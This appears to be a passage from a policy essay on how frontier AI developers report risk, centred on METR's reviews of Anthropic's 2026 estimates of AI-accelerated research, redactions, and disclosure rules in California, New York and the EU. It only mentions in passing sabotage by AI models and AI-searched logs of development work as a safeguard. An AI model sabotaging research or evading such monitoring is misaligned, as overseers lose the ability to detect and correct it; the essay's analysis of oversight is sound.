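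Kinniment and colleagues also wrote that capabilities are getting harder to measure. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people it tested, and much of what remains to be measured therefore has no answer that a program can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tests. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Results like these depend on the judges as well as the model, and resampling the tasks would not reveal a bias the judges share.

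*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing another outlet, put the new horizon at about a work week, but the 27-hour estimate is closer to three and a half working days. The headline and opening paragraphs mention no interval, though they stress that models fell short on judgement.

The figures reach policymakers too. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer on lessons for AI policy, calls METR's chart a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a major synthesis of research on AI's capabilities and risks. Nguyen and Fithian credit the chart with helping the campaign to slow AI development, whose supporters include US Senator Bernie Sanders. Omitting the intervals for single models matters relatively little for arguments about the pace of progress, because ErnestScribbler's doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version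 of the analysis. It would matter much more for a rule that applied to a model once its horizon passed a fixed number of hours, because reporting a horizon as "about" some number of hours hides how far off the estimate could be.

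## Anthropic's 2026 estimates of how much AI speeds its research

Anthropic's policy has a numerical threshold of this kind, but for the pace of progress rather than the length of tasks. The company treats it as a warning sign if its models improve about twice as fast as they used to, plausibly because AI is doing the research. In February and August 2026, Anthropic reported that the danger from automated research was low. METR agreed both times but objected to how Anthropic argued for that conclusion. METR also read a private version of the August report, so outsiders can compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote for a smaller audience.

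### A doubling as an early warning

Anthropic worries about a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, and the improved AI does the next round of research faster. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company's description of the worst case, "something like a 10³–10¹⁰× effective scaleup within a year". This is roughly the gain from training with a thousand to ten billion times as much computing power.

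Anthropic introduced a separate threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in March 2025 and reworded it in July 2026. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the current version as two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research.
- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to extra computing power or other inputs.

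If a model's score on a broad index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, the pace is 1.9 times the old one, just below the threshold. But the definition leaves a lot to Anthropic's judgement, because the company has to choose the earlier period to compare with and decide what it expects and which causes are plausible.

Anthropic calls a doubling "a potential early warning, rather than evidence that the threat has already materialized". Crossing the threshold still matters because the policy lists safeguards that Anthropic plans to complete by then. They include ambitious security projects and complete logs of important AI development work, which AI systems would search for signs of trouble. Mowshowitz thought the company was not close to finishing them. Anthropic therefore had a practical reason to prefer the conclusion that the threshold had not yet been crossed, whether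 or not this influenced anyone.

### February's "very low"

The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated four kinds of catastrophic risk. Automated research got the lowest rating, "very low". Anthropic reasoned that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, could do long software tasks to a high standard but was far from fully automating research. It rated two of the other risks "very low but not negligible" and the risk of new chemical and biological weapons "low", with substantial uncertainty. The section on automated research took up about five pages, compared with about 45 for sabotage by AI models.

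Some of the evidence came from a survey of how staff used the model. In its May review, METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and noted that its own earlier research had shown that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Sample size matters because, even if none of 20 randomly chosen employees thought a model could replace a colleague, up to 14% of all employees could still think so, at 95% confidence.

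METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. Its more fundamental objection was that Anthropic's February argument hardly addressed what AI could do before it fully automated research. A model may make all researchers much faster even if it can't replace any of them.

Anthropic was expected to revise the report, so METR wrote a second review that took the planned changes into account. This updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, still found the conclusion inadequately supported.

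METR still agreed that the risk was very low, though it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the original report. It agreed because its own tests of Opus 4.6 supported that conclusion, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field since its release.

METR thus gave the report little weight while accepting its conclusion. A regulator without its own tests would have had nothing else to rely on. There is no sign that Anthropic had a higher estimate in mind, so the faults METR found were not padding. But weak evidence, like unpredictable padding, reduces the weight a careful reader can give a report, and a reader who finds an answer miscounted in the developer's favor may suspect both weak evidence and padding.

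### One estimate in two versions

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covered an unreleased model, which Anthropic called Model 2, and events up to 15 July, a week after the reworded threshold took effect. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic saw signs of acceleration in automated research.

Anthropic had more evidence this time. One new test, CoBench, measured how often a model could find the root cause of a problem that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Mowshowitz gives scores of 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5 and 62.8% for Model 2. Anthropic thought a model would need to score about 85% to fully substitute for its research staff. The company also considered how AI could speed up research without fully automating it, an analysis METR had said was missing in February.

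According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic stated in the public version of the report that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

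Anthropic was not entirely confident in the public version either. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) quotes the company as being "less confident" than before. Still, a reader told "not yet by a factor of 2" could easily imagine an estimate of 1.3 or 1.5.

METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied progress at 1.97 times the old rate. Over a year, that pace brings only 11 days less progress, measured at the old rate, than an exact doubling would. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

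In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". Both can be true because Anthropic set the threshold well below the level at which it expected a catastrophe.

### METR's own estimate for October

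On the same day, METR published a separate study of how fast Anthropic was progressing by October. The two are easy to confuse because their main numbers, 1.97 and 1.9, are so close. The 1.97 came from a single indicator in Anthropic's private report on the situation in July, while METR estimated the 1.9 itself from newer data.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff work on the study for eleven weeks. It held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

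The estimate of 1.9 is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast the scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they had risen since March 2024. The 95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, covers uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of models. METR also tried other assumptions, such as different distributions of question difficulty, and most fitted the data about equally well.

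Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds two figures from system cards that came out before METR's study.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
| System card for a Claude Haiku model | About 1.7 |
| METR, main analysis | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, other modelling choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
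| METR, with models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR, overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Including unreleased models helped raise the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. METR thought the much lower 1.4 might be due to Anthropic's earlier scores being too low, or to other developers tuning their models more closely to benchmarks. Not everyone on the team agreed with the overall judgement, which also drew on evidence that METR could not publish.

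METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

### Twelve times faster at what?

Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure for their own work. In informal polls on the company's chat system, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Even if the answers were accurate, overall progress could still be about twice as fast, because it depends on more than researchers' work.

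Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, shows how the numbers could fit together. Models improve because companies use more computing power for training and because researchers find better methods. Suppose each used to supply half of the progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, better methods must arrive three times as fast to double the total:

0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2

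If better methods used to supply two-thirds of the progress, they would need to arrive 2.5 times as fast. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and Cotra assumes it matters about as much as labour, so the rate at which new methods arrive grows only with the square root of labour. Tripling that rate then takes nine times as much labour. The requirement grows as easier discoveries run out, and Cotra's very uncertain guess is that it is now about tenfold.

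Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an earlier outside estimate, has a similar pattern. It suggests that a fourfold increase in labour would make progress about 1.75 times as fast. Cotra's simpler arithmetic gives 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast.

Anthropic also reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In July, Kwa (2026) argued that, if the code was as good and as concise as before, this increase implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagreed.

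A developer could therefore report that AI makes its research 12, 8 or 2 times faster without necessarily contradicting itself. The threshold concerns only the pace of overall progress, so a regulator would need to know which quantity a figure describes before judging whether it is high. As with time horizons, a developer could quote whichever figure suited its audience.

### What "less than 2" leaves out

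We can roughly estimate how much information the public wording lost by treating METR's 1.9 as the median and assuming that the logarithm of the true pace follows half a bell curve on each side of it. This is the same kind of approximation as the earlier one for time horizons, and it is only illustrative.

The upper end of the interval, 2.8, should lie 1.96 standard deviations above the median. One standard deviation on that side is therefore

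ln(2.8 / 1.9) / 1.96 = 0.198

and a pace of 2 lies

ln(2 / 1.9) / 0.198 = 0.26

standard deviations above the median. The chance that the true pace exceeds 2 is about 40%.

The next table applies the same upward spread to other central estimates. "Less than 2" would accurately describe all of them.

| Central estimate | Chance that the true pace exceeds 2 |
|---|---|
| 1.4 | 4% |
| 1.7 | 21% |
| 1.9 | 40% |
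| 1.97 | 47% |

Anthropic's private belief that its estimate was probably too high would lower the last figure. If it put the chance of this at 60%, with a central estimate of 1.97, the chance of exceeding 2 would be about 38%. Anthropic published no such percentage, and the spread comes from METR's October data, so 38% is only a guess at what Anthropic might have believed in the summer.

The chance of exceeding 2 depends little on the width of the interval, because 2 is close to the middle. If the range from METR's other modelling choices, 1.1 to 2.9, were the 95% interval, that chance would be about 41%. But the chance of a pace below 1.5 would rise from 2.5% to about 20%, which would make the case for a small acceleration much stronger.

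A regulator that acts on small probabilities would want the extra security in place at a 38% probability, but it might reasonably wait after reading "not yet by a factor of 2".

### Fair summary or missing doubt?

Anthropic can reasonably defend its wording. Its central estimate of the speed-up was below 2, and it thought the true figure was probably lower still, so "not yet" was the answer it believed was more likely. It told the public that the speed-up was significant. It also showed METR the private version and let METR publish its disagreement, which a company trying to mislead people would be unlikely to do. METR, which had seen much more than the public, agreed that the risk was low.

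The case against the wording is that Anthropic left out the information readers most needed. Whether the estimate was 1.4 or 1.97 made little difference to the verdict, but it greatly affected how much a reader should rely on that verdict. Commercial secrecy is a weak excuse, because saying "Our estimate is just below 2, and we may already have passed it" gives a rival no useful technique. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review, yet METR evidently still made the point in November.

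The public wording was probably accurate but gave readers too little information. It stated a verdict on a borderline case and made the case look clearer than it was. Nothing in the two versions shows that anybody intended this, and it wasn't padding in the strict sense, since no published number differed from Anthropic's best estimate. People often summarise a long technical argument by its conclusion, and the threshold provided an obvious one.

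METR's response is a rare record of how an expert reader reacts to seeing both the public report and the private figures. METR kept using Anthropic's data and accepted the company's view of the overall risk, but substituted its own verdict on the threshold. A regulator with the private figures might do the same. If it had only the public report and later learned how close the estimate had been, it would have good reason to think the threshold might have been reached the next time Anthropic reported that it had not.

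### The redactions

In the October study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions, and say whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the kinds of evidence involved. According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld material included estimates of progress in algorithms, important intermediate measures, and details of forecasts and bottlenecks.

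According to METR, Anthropic said it made the redactions to withhold confidential details that might help rival developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, defended the redactions on social media. Brinsa, citing the Associated Press, reports that McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought the exact size of the speed-up was hard to state. He conceded that the redactions would make the conclusions harder for outsiders to verify, but said publishing the details could hurt Anthropic commercially and help its competitors speed up.

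This argument is stronger than the one for leaving out how close the August estimate was. Describing which methods work or what limits the company's progress could help a competitor. If the danger is that AI develops too fast, publishing that information might also increase the danger. But the secrecy also protects Anthropic's business, and outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material was dangerous to release.

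The public therefore has to trust METR instead of Anthropic, and METR thought readers had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. METR disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. It also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion.

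Anthropic could have told readers more without revealing any methods by letting METR publish two probabilities that the pace had doubled, one based on all the evidence and one implied by the public benchmark scores. The difference would show whether the secret evidence made a doubling more or less likely, and by how much. METR's overall judgement of "about 2" gives readers some of this information, since it is slightly higher than the 1.9 from the benchmarks.

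### Had Anthropic crossed the threshold?

Cotra concluded from METR's study and the text of the policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She had not seen the redacted evidence, and she was giving her own opinion, not METR's.

If the pace had doubled and AI had caused 80% of the increase, the policy's condition would seem to be met, because it requires only that the acceleration be plausibly due to AI. The wording is open to a stricter reading, however. AI alone would have raised the pace to only 1.8 times the old rate, so a strict reader could say that AI had not yet doubled it.

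The comparison period is a better reason for doubt. The policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much, whereas METR compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. If its fastest earlier rate was 20% higher than the rate METR used, a measured doubling would be an increase by a factor of only about 1.7 under the policy's definition.

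In the week of METR's study, Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

The policy allows this because a company only has to expect a doubling to meet the threshold. That wording also let Anthropic announce that it had met the threshold without conceding that its August verdict was wrong. But it makes the August verdict harder to understand, because a company whose pace has almost doubled and is still increasing would presumably expect it to double before long. Unless the policy states how far ahead the company must look, a regulator can't tell when an expected doubling meets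 the threshold.

Investors learned of the change within days, but readers of the risk reports might have had to wait months for the next edition. A regulator relying only on Anthropic's risk reports would have had the August report's "not yet", which described the situation in mid-July.

Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing METR's investigation and accepted the redactions in return. He also endorsed journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company so that legislators could read the full report. The proposal is evidence of how outside observers reacted to the redactions, but it doesn't show whether any legislator or official trusted Anthropic's figures less.

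## Disclosure laws and outside auditors

California and New York have passed laws that make developers publish summaries of their risk assessments, and the European Union has a code under which developers send full reports to a regulator. Whether these rules reward padding, punish it or do neither depends largely on whether developers must state an estimate, because nobody can show that an unstated estimate is false.

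### California's ban on misleading statements

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A model trained with fewer falls outside the law, however capable it is. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have the most duties. They must publish a framework describing their thresholds and safeguards and, with each new model, summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results.

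*California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced by AGORA, forbids developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk". It exempts a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Both conditions must hold, so a sincere but careless claim is not protected. A separate clause bans large developers from making false or misleading statements about whether they follow their own frameworks.

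As written, the ban applies to padding in either direction. A company that exaggerated a danger for publicity would be making a false statement about catastrophic risk, just like one that hid a danger. But the exception probably protects most overstatement, because a developer that overstates an uncertain risk as a precaution can usually argue that it acted reasonably and in good faith.

Legislators added this exception by amendment, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation, according to a similar analysis for the California Legislature. The smallest company that can incur the penalty has revenue of $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than a day's revenue for any company it applies to. If the state had a 10% chance of detecting and proving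 a violation, the expected penalty would be at most $100,000. A company might still fear the publicity, or a case involving many violations.

Whistleblowers may deter padding more than the penalty does. The law protects employees who assess catastrophic risks when they report a violation to the Attorney General, the only official who can sue for the penalty. These employees are likely to know the developer's best estimate, which an outsider would struggle to prove.

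Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. They send these every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries are exempt from public-records requests, so a developer can be franker in them than in public, but the office sees only what the developer chooses to summarise.

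*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an online discussion, raises the objection that the ban on false statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. Large developers still have to publish the summaries, but they can keep them vague, and the law doesn't require a probability. A penalty for false statements could push developers towards deniable vagueness, much as concern for reputation pushed people towards deniable lies in Tergiman and Villeval's experiments.

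### New York's near-copy

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amendment in March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's ban and its good-faith exception almost word for word. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

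The original act barred developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading "statements or omissions", as the National Law Review summarised it. The amended version drops both "knowingly" and "omissions". Dropping "knowingly" makes a case easier to bring, though the good-faith exception partly reverses that effect. "Omissions" was the word that most clearly covered a developer who publishes a verdict but leaves out their doubts about it. The state could still bring a case against such a developer, because a true statement can mislead by what it omits, but the case would be harder to argue.

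The final act also lacks the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It may prove stronger than California's law in one respect, because it creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that can consider additional reporting requirements. The office might be able to ask developers for best estimates and safety margins without another law.

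### Europe's stated safety margins

The EU's code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers that sign it get less paperwork and more legal certainty and trust. But under the code's own terms, following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

The safety chapter of the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) requires a developer to estimate "the probability and severity of harm" from each major risk. The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin" for factors such as weak elicitation and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". Its report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, must include the estimates and "details of the safety margins incorporated".

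Of the three sets of rules, this one comes closest to what the NRC asked of reactor owners in 1988. It requires the developer to disclose padding, which turns the padding into a safety margin. However, the estimate may be "quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative", and a regulator can't subtract a margin from an estimate such as "moderate", which the code gives as an example.

The code also covers slack in the testing itself. Developers must elicit a model's abilities at least as well as the people who might misuse it could. They must report how they did so, all the relevant results, and at least five randomly chosen samples from each evaluation. The code suggests that one sign of a healthy company is that its incentives "encourage an unbiased assessment" of risk. The two state laws have no counterpart to this.

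Developers who sign must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached. They may give these estimates as time ranges or probability distributions, which outsiders could later score if they saw them.

The code is less even-handed about corrections. A developer must update its report when it has reason to believe that its case for calling the risk acceptable "has been materially undermined". This duty does not apply when the developer learns that it overstated the danger, whereas the NRC's reporting rule covered errors in both directions. Developers may catch some overstatements during the code's six-monthly updates for the most capable models, but only if they look for them.

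### One belief, three reports

Suppose a developer believes there is a 40% chance that its new model has crossed a threshold for biological weapons. It could report "not crossed", "we cannot rule it out" or "40%".

| Report | California now, New York from January | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| "Not crossed" | Open to challenge as misleading, though the good-faith exception may protect it | Too little, because the developer must add an estimate, a margin and a justification |
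| "We cannot rule it out" | Very hard to challenge, because it is true | Too little alone, but an estimate in words could complete it |
| "40%" | Hard to challenge if the developer really believes it | Useful, but the developer must also estimate the harm |

A developer that reported "not crossed" could argue in court that it had given the more likely answer. The state could reply that readers would read that as a confident finding. The outcome might depend on the developer's own framework. If the framework requires stronger safeguards unless the developer can rule out having crossed the threshold, a 40% doubt would contradict any claim to have followed it. If the framework requires only a holistic judgement, the state would have a much weaker case.

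Saying "We cannot rule it out" is the safest choice legally, even though it gives a regulator little information. An honest "40%" is riskier for the developer because the state could compare it with a 60% figure in internal messages. The good-faith exception should protect a developer whose estimate simply turns out to be wrong, but a cautious company lawyer would probably still prefer the vaguer phrase. The state laws punish provable padding, which gives developers a reason not to state a number that could be shown to be padded.

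Under the EU code, the developer would have to go further, because the chance of crossing a threshold is not yet a probability of harm. Say it believes that a model with the ability has a 0.5% chance of contributing to a serious attack in a year, even with safeguards. The estimated risk is then

0.4 × 0.5% = 0.2%

To add a margin, the developer might assume that the model has certainly crossed the threshold, which raises the figure to 0.5%. An AI Office official who saw both figures could use either one. If the developer reported only 0.5% as its estimate, it would be padding the estimate and arguably breaching its commitment to describe the margin.

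### What the STREAM standard asks for

Laws that call for a "summary" leave its contents largely to the developer. STREAM, a voluntary standard, is much more specific. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew it up in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological ability. A report gets a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion, and one that falls short on any of them doesn't give outsiders enough information to scrutinise the tests. The standard grades only the reporting, so a report on a poor test can still get full marks.

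For each score, the developer must give a measure of uncertainty, such as a 95% confidence interval, and, for full credit, the number of times it ran the test. In an invented example, a model scores 47.3% on average, with a 95% interval from 42.1% to 52.5%. If the developer had set its danger line at 50%, there would be a roughly 15% chance that the model's true average is above the line, assuming normally distributed errors. A score of 47% reported without the interval would look safe. Like METR's intervals, this one doesn't account for the possibility that weak elicitation lowered the score.

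Five further criteria concern how the developer interprets its results:

- what it concludes about the model, and which evidence led it there
- what results would have changed its conclusion, and whether it told anyone credible in advance
- how it expects performance to change in the next three to six months
- how long its staff had to consider the results before release
- whether they had notable doubts or disagreements

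OpenAI's report on ChatGPT agent gave readers no threshold for High capability. Stating a threshold in advance prevents a developer from moving it after seeing the results. Moving it is a form of padding, even though every published score remains accurate.

McCaslin and colleagues also point out that a comparison with human experts can accidentally overstate a model's danger if the experts score too low because they have too little time, poor tools or no reason to try hard. STREAM therefore calls for developers to report how they recruited, equipped and paid the experts. Weak elicitation of the model would instead understate the danger.

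Under STREAM, a developer with a 40% doubt about whether its model has crossed a threshold would have to mention the doubt as a notable uncertainty, but could describe it in words without giving a probability. The developer could also leave out dangerous details if it showed them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and published a statement from that body.

### Promises that are hard to break

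California and New York can both penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework. Like a sales manager who proposes her own target, the developer can most easily avoid falling short by promising little.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most of the companies could have promised much more just by copying what others already did.

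The areas that matter most for padding were among the weakest. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Companies often defined thresholds with words such as "severe" or "acceptable" and no measurable conditions. They also qualified many promises about important decisions, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit.

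These low scores don't show that the companies behaved badly. Stelling and colleagues graded written commitments, which may be weaker or stronger than actual practice, and they compared a young field with industries that have decades of experience. The frameworks have also changed since, and companies had already weakened some commitments without a clear justification. California now requires a developer to publish its reasons within 30 days of a material change to its framework. This makes weakened commitments visible, but the law doesn't stop a company from replacing a commitment with one too weak to break.

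### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. In early December, the administration's AI task force and the companies set deadlines for four of the accord's central goals. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, calls the accord "nonbinding".

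The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists the six companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Stan (2026) adds in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

An auditor of internal controls checks whether a company follows its procedures. A company can follow every procedure and still publish a padded number if the procedures let managers adjust the evaluators' estimate. To catch this, an auditor would have to see the evaluators' best estimate before managers edited the report. In the earlier formula for regulator trust, an audit that reduced the variance due to padding from 5 to 1 would raise the weight a regulator gives a report from 0.4 to about 0.67. An audit might not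 reduce padding, since the effectiveness of the audit made no significant difference to honesty in one budgeting experiment.

An auditor's approval is also worth more when the auditor is independent. The EU code defines an independent evaluator as one with no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer. A single fee might not amount to dependence, but a firm that earned most of its income from one AI company would have a strong reason to keep that company happy.

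Congress is considering stronger measures. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the newsletter Transformer in December 2026, three major proposals would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which would give developers a stronger incentive to understate the model's abilities. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would reduce the information asymmetry itself by placing government evaluators inside the companies.

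### Who may hold findings back

An outside evaluator can help a regulator only if its findings reach the regulator. Existing arrangements divide control over them in different ways.

| Arrangement | Who sees the full version | What the developer can hold back |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York laws | The developer, which must keep it for five years | Trade secrets and security details, if it describes and justifies the redaction |
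| EU code, report to the AI Office | The AI Office | Only what national security law requires |
| EU code, outside tests of released models | The evaluator | Publication for up to 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases |
| METR's October study of Anthropic | METR, for the data it could examine | Non-public evidence, but not the main conclusions |

Anthropic defended its redactions in METR's study by saying the details could help rivals. That is a reasonable argument against publishing the details, but a much weaker one against showing them to a regulator that has to keep them confidential. The EU code mostly avoids the problem this way. It also requires external evaluators who need access to commercial secrets to protect them.

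When access is confidential, fewer people can find mistakes. A busy official might not have noticed the miscounted survey answer that METR found in Anthropic's February evidence. Open evidence lets critics with different expertise test a conclusion, so readers don't have to choose between trusting the developer and trusting its evaluator. A sensible compromise would be to publish estimates, uncertainties and disagreements, which rarely reveal a method, and to show the technical details only to the regulator and the evaluator.

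A veto does more damage than a redaction because readers may not know that anyone used it. Suppose an evaluator examines ten companies and finds serious problems at four. If two of the four withdraw before publication and nobody announces it, readers will see problems at two of eight companies, or 25%, when the true rate was 40%. Companies could withdraw from METR's early 2026 assessment in this way, although there is no evidence that any did so to hide a bad result. Announcing every withdrawal would remove most of this bias without revealing any secrets.

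The 30-day limit in the EU code offers some protection against a veto, but it applies to evaluators who test models already on the market and would not clearly cover a study like METR's, which used internal data. The code also bans legal or technical retaliation against evaluators who follow its rules, though a developer could still decline to invite a critical evaluator back.

### What officials have shown about trust

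California and New York both included a finding in their laws that "not all developers" provide information that is "consistent and sufficient". The legislatures objected to gaps and uneven formats but did not accuse developers of padding. Both based their laws on frameworks that the companies had invented, which suggests that they considered the companies' own work usable if the law required it.

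*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by an expert group that the governor had convened, recommended greater transparency as part of a "trust but verify" approach. The legislature called the group's principles "sound", but the law that followed does more to make developers report than to verify what they report. Developers must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but they don't have to involve any. New York considered compulsory audits and then dropped them, which is only weak evidence that legislators trusted the companies, because cost or lobbying could also explain the decision.

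Surveys cited by McCaslin and colleagues suggest wide public support for testing advanced models and reporting the results. But people may want such reports because they distrust the companies, and the surveys don't show how an official would use a reported result. The two legislatures also meant citizens' confidence, not regulator trust, when they wrote that transparency could increase "public trust".

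One rule in the EU code makes a benefit depend directly on officials' trust in a developer. A developer may deliver its full report up to 15 business days late, but only if the AI Office considers it to be "acting in good faith" and receives an interim report without delay. Those three weeks could be valuable to a company in a hurry to release a model. If the AI Office published which developers asked for the extra time and which received it, outsiders could check whether those with a record of padded or vague reports were refused more often.
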